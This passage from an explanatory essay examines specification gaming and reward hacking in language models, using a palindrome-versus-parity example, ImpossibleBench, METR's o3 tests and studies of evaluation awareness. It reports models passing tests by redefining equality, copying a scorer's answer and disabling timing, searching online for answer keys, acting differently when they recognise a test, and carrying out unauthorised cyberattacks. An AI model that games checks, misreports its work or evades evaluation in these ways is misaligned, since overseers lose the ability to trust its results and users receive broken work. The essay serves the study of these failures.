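The learner also has to ask useful questions. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, calculate which ones to ask. A language model writes a set of candidate programs, each weighted by how plausible the model rates it. The method draws a fixed sample of inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs on all of them. It then asks about the input whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about which group is right, and discards the programs that the answer contradicts. It repeats this until one group has more than half the weight.

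If the correct group starts with a share *p* of the weight (at most one half), no other group starts with more, and each answer provides at least γ bits of information, the exact version of this method finds the correct group after at most

⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. With p = 1/1,000 and γ = 0.7, that is 13 questions, far fewer than the 300 or so random inputs needed to rule out an error rate of 1%.

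On CodeARC, the method raised the accuracy of the small model Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2% when it started with ten examples. It lowered the accuracy of another, Ministral-8B, from 26.4% to 22.6%. Chan and Cotterell found the language models overconfident. The group with the most weight at the start was correct much less often than its weight implied, so the method sometimes settled on a wrong program too early.

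All the questions come from the fixed sample, so they can't distinguish two rules that give the same outputs on every input in it. If the sample came from the one-flip palindrome generator, parity and the palindrome test would be two such rules. The method would put them in one group and return either one. Adding a single two-flip string to the sample would split the group, and one question could then distinguish the two rules.

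## When exploiting a dataset counts as specification gaming

In the palindrome experiment, Singhal and colleagues asked for a concise function that "accurately approximates the underlying relationship". They also mentioned a "target function" but didn't specify it. A parity program fully meets this request and can be slightly shorter than a palindrome test. The published score isn't enough to determine which rule the selected program used. If it used parity, whether that counts as specification gaming depends on what the term requires besides a high score.

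### Intent, reward and information

Specification gaming requires a gap between what designers want and what they measure, and something that favours high scores on the measure. Many people would also require that the model had some information about what the designers wanted, because without it the model could only do what they wanted by chance.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation gives it a high score, whatever the model knew. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies behaviour as cheating when a model leaves the defined scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Using parity is gaming under the first, broader definition but isn't cheating under AISI's, because the only kind of function the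 prompt rules out is a trainable model.

The palindrome task clearly has a gap between what it is meant to test and what it measures, but the reward is weak. The model gets no feedback from the validation set, and the selection step would keep a palindrome test as readily as a parity program. Any tendency to exploit the data would have to come from the model's earlier training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reasons similarly about its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). ("Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming.) Models receive no reward for their scores on those tests, so METR treats their exploits as evidence of what they learned in training.

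A model can infer which rule the designers meant from the strings, though not from the labels. Someone testing parity would probably draw strings at random, and only about one in 560 trillion 100-bit strings with an even number of ones is a palindrome. Yet all of the roughly fifty positives in the training set are palindromes. A model that detected the mirrored halves would have overwhelming evidence that symmetry mattered to the designers. A model that counted the ones first and stopped once it had every label right would miss this evidence, even though the same strings were in its prompt.

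A reasoning trace might show which of these happened. If the model noticed the symmetry and returned parity anyway, "gaming" would start to be a fair description, though the model could still have been simply following the request for a concise function.

### The case for blaming the specification

A model that returns parity doesn't break any instruction. The designers knew which rule they meant and wrote the script that drew the strings. They could have included a negative example with two flips or added a word to the prompt. On this view, parity is a correct answer to a badly posed question, and the useful response is to fix the question, which also helps with every later model.

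Experiments with clearer instructions partly support this view. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) starts from benchmarks in which a model writes code to match a description and automatic checks, called unit tests, determine whether the code works. It then uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results from the same code. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests. Like a two-flip string in the palindrome task, the altered test is a case where two rules that usually agree give different answers.

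The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On short programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, GPT-5 and o3 passed the conflicting tests more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When a stricter prompt was used, with instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test and not to shape their code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

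On SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from large software projects, Zhong and colleagues also let models hand a faulty task to a human. This cut the exploitation rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the behaviour seems to depend on whether the instructions say what to do about a faulty test.

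The specification doesn't fully explain these results, however. GPT-5's 54% came under a strict prompt, and it passed 76% of the one-off tasks under the same kind of prompt. Some of the methods are also hard to explain as misunderstandings. Models redefined equality so that every comparison came out true, or had their code count the tests' calls so that it could return a different result the second time.

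### The case for blaming the system

Early examples of specification gaming involved systems that could not have known what people intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximize its score learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of races or of what people wanted from the game. Modern language models have such knowledge, and METR argues that ignorance no longer explains why they game specifications.

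In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The model wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, then returned that answer. The code also disabled a step needed to measure its running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

Stating the intention in the prompt made little difference. METR ran o3 on another task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often its first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

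| Addition to the prompt | Responses that planned an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per prompt, chance could explain the differences between the rows. But o3 planned an exploit in most runs even after METR had asked it not to, so an unclear request is unlikely to explain the behavior. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

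A model's later answer about its conduct is imperfect evidence of what it knew at the time. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be in line with the user's wishes. AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time when asked. They may have failed to recognize it as cheating, or recognized it without admitting it.

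A tester could easily ask a similar question in the palindrome experiment, by showing a model its parity program and the training strings and asking which rule the designers probably had in mind. If the model answered "palindromes", that would show it could infer the intent, but not that it had done so when it wrote the program.

### Whether the blame matters

Someone deciding whether to use a program may not care who is at fault. A parity program accepts 1100 whether the model overlooked the symmetry or deliberately ignored it. Rogero gives the example of a network that Zech and colleagues (2018) trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network learned to recognize scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It had no information about its designers' intentions, but a missed diagnosis would harm a patient all the same. Rogero counts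 this as reward hacking, although many researchers would call it a spurious correlation.

This argument is sound for deciding whether to trust a finished program, but much weaker for predicting what the model that wrote it will do next. A clearer request should help a model that misunderstood the original, as it did with GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, but a model that understood the request and put the score first may keep doing so, as o3 did in METR's test.

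Training experiments also suggest that the instructions affect what a model learns from an exploit. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Rogero summarizes, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, was more successful. An exploit still earns a high score, but it no longer goes against the instructions. Nobody fully understands why the method works, and it has known gaps. A plausible explanation is that learning to act against what people want does more damage than the exploit itself. If so, training on one-flip palindromes, where using parity breaks no instruction, should do less harm than training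 on tests that contradict the stated task.

Reward hacking may have serious wider effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues studied a model they call Hacker-Opus. Before it learned to reward hack, the model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents involving AI agents. Rogero describes one such incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

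### Two goals that fit the same training

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the training data fit two goals and a system learns the one its designers did not intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention the famous example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running right had always worked.

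The two failures differ in whether the measure gave credit for a wrong result. When o3 copied the scorer's answer, it got credit for a routine that did none of the computation the task required. The coin agent earned its rewards properly because it did reach the coin, and its mistake appeared only in new levels.

By this test, the palindrome case resembles goal misgeneralization, because parity goes wrong only on strings the generator never draws.

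| Case | Did a wrong result earn credit? | What could the system know about the intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ran right | No | Only what the rewards implied |
| Parity on one-flip palindromes | No | The labels, and strings with mirrored halves |
| Boat that circled | Yes, points without finishing the race | Only the game's score |
| Code that passes ImpossibleBench | Yes, it violates the description | A written description of the task |
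| o3's graphics routine | Yes, a copied answer | Written instructions, which it could interpret |

The resemblance is imperfect because training gave the coin agent a lasting tendency to run right, while the palindrome data did not change the model's weights and a parity program has no goals.

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is to add training examples on which the two goals conflict. For example, levels with the coin on the left would penalize running right, and a string with two flips would rule out parity. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail with a model that has learned to pursue whatever the grader rewards. It would follow the new rewards too, so it would look just like a model that shared its designers' aims.

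To separate these possibilities, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards honesty, and the other implied that it rewards finishing the task by any means. In each set, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that ignored the grader would not break the promise more often when it believed the grader would reward doing so.

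Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, which suggests that the model became more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The released o3 had further training, so these rates may not apply to it.

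The researchers also tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to exploit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version.

The same method could show whether a model's choice between the palindrome test and parity depends on its beliefs about the grader. If the choice stayed the same whatever the documents implied, an ordinary preference for one rule would be a better explanation than reward-seeking.

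### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model can do this in much the same way that it discovers a sampling rule, because the way designers write test prompts can leave traces that ordinary requests lack. Traces of the generator predict the label in the palindrome data, and similar traces in a safety test may let the model infer that someone is examining its behaviour.

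*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for these traces in models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and finds that the signal in smaller models depends heavily on a few words or phrases. As models approach 12 billion parameters, they show more reasoning about the situation and more memorization of benchmarks.

Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary deployment prompts. At each model's best layer, the classifier ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

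This kind of experiment can also have a leak. If evaluation prompts are longer or more neatly formatted than deployment prompts, a classifier could separate them by length or format without detecting any concept of a test. A good control would be to rewrite prompts from each source in the style of the other. If the classifier could still separate the two sources, that would show only that the information is present in the model. It would take a further experiment to show that the information affects what the model does.

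There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recount that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its expressed awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' own tests, models very rarely mentioned being tested. They treat this as a lower limit on how often models recognize a test, since a model can recognize one without mentioning it and many companies don't release full reasoning traces.

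The effect on a safety score can be large. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

(1 − r) · m.

If the model recognizes 80% of the tests and misbehaves in 2% of them overall, *m* is 10%. Misbehaviour could therefore be five times as common in similar situations in ordinary use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, as in the tests.

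Awareness of being tested can also make a model seem less safe than it is. METR suggests that models may exploit its tasks because they see them as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, a test would overstate how often the model takes similar shortcuts in real work. Interpreting a safety score therefore requires evidence of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often the model is aware.

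Experiments in which a grader rewards something other than what the user wants face the same difficulty. Højmark and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5.5 treats the conflict as a test and submits the code the user would prefer. They changed the models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this, since a model can mistake a preference stated in the prompt for a test.

A model that recognizes a test can also look for the answers. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures on BrowseComp, a web-search test.

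After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Like ImpossibleBench, this exercise tests whether a model follows the rules even when that means failing the task. It will be less informative if models learn to recognize impossible exercises as tests.

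### Whether better search reaches more leaks

A model that can try more ideas should find more ways to score well, including unintended ones. The palindrome task supports this only in part, because better search also made it possible to find the target rule. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking found neither the palindrome rule nor parity.

GPT-5-Thinking could write a parity program. On another task in the study, where the target rule was the parity of all 100 bits, it scored 100% without tools, as did two open-weight models, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and OLMo-3-32B. The same calculation, with the labels swapped if necessary, would have given all three a perfect score on the palindromes, but they scored between 50% and 53%. A model that can write an exploit will therefore use it only if its search tries it on the right problem.

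Other experiments show that training and extra attempts can increase exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems such as mathematics and coding. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The average relative increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. This is partly because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

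More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task on which more effort reduced gaming. On ImpossibleBench, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average exploit rate from 33% to 38%, while success on the ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

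Access to the scoring code may matter more than extra reasoning. METR found that o3 used exploits in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. The model could read the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, although METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful exploits fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks.

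Reports from 2026 describe models using wider access in more elaborate ways. Rogero cites an audit in which the coding company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. Cursor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

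Stronger models do not always game more. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking among more capable models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

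The conflicting results make more sense if we distinguish the exploits a model can find from those it uses. Better search helps a model find more exploits, but it also helps the model solve more tasks honestly, which may leave it with less reason to use them. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which some models that did not reward hack on the standard tasks did so on harder versions, as one would expect if models turn to exploits when they get stuck.

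No model can solve an impossible task without violating its description, so honest solutions can't explain a lower rate of exploitation on these tasks. The newer Claude models exploited them less often than their predecessors did. Since the newer models were also better at coding, the decline probably reflects a change in how Anthropic trained them rather than a lack of skill at finding exploits.
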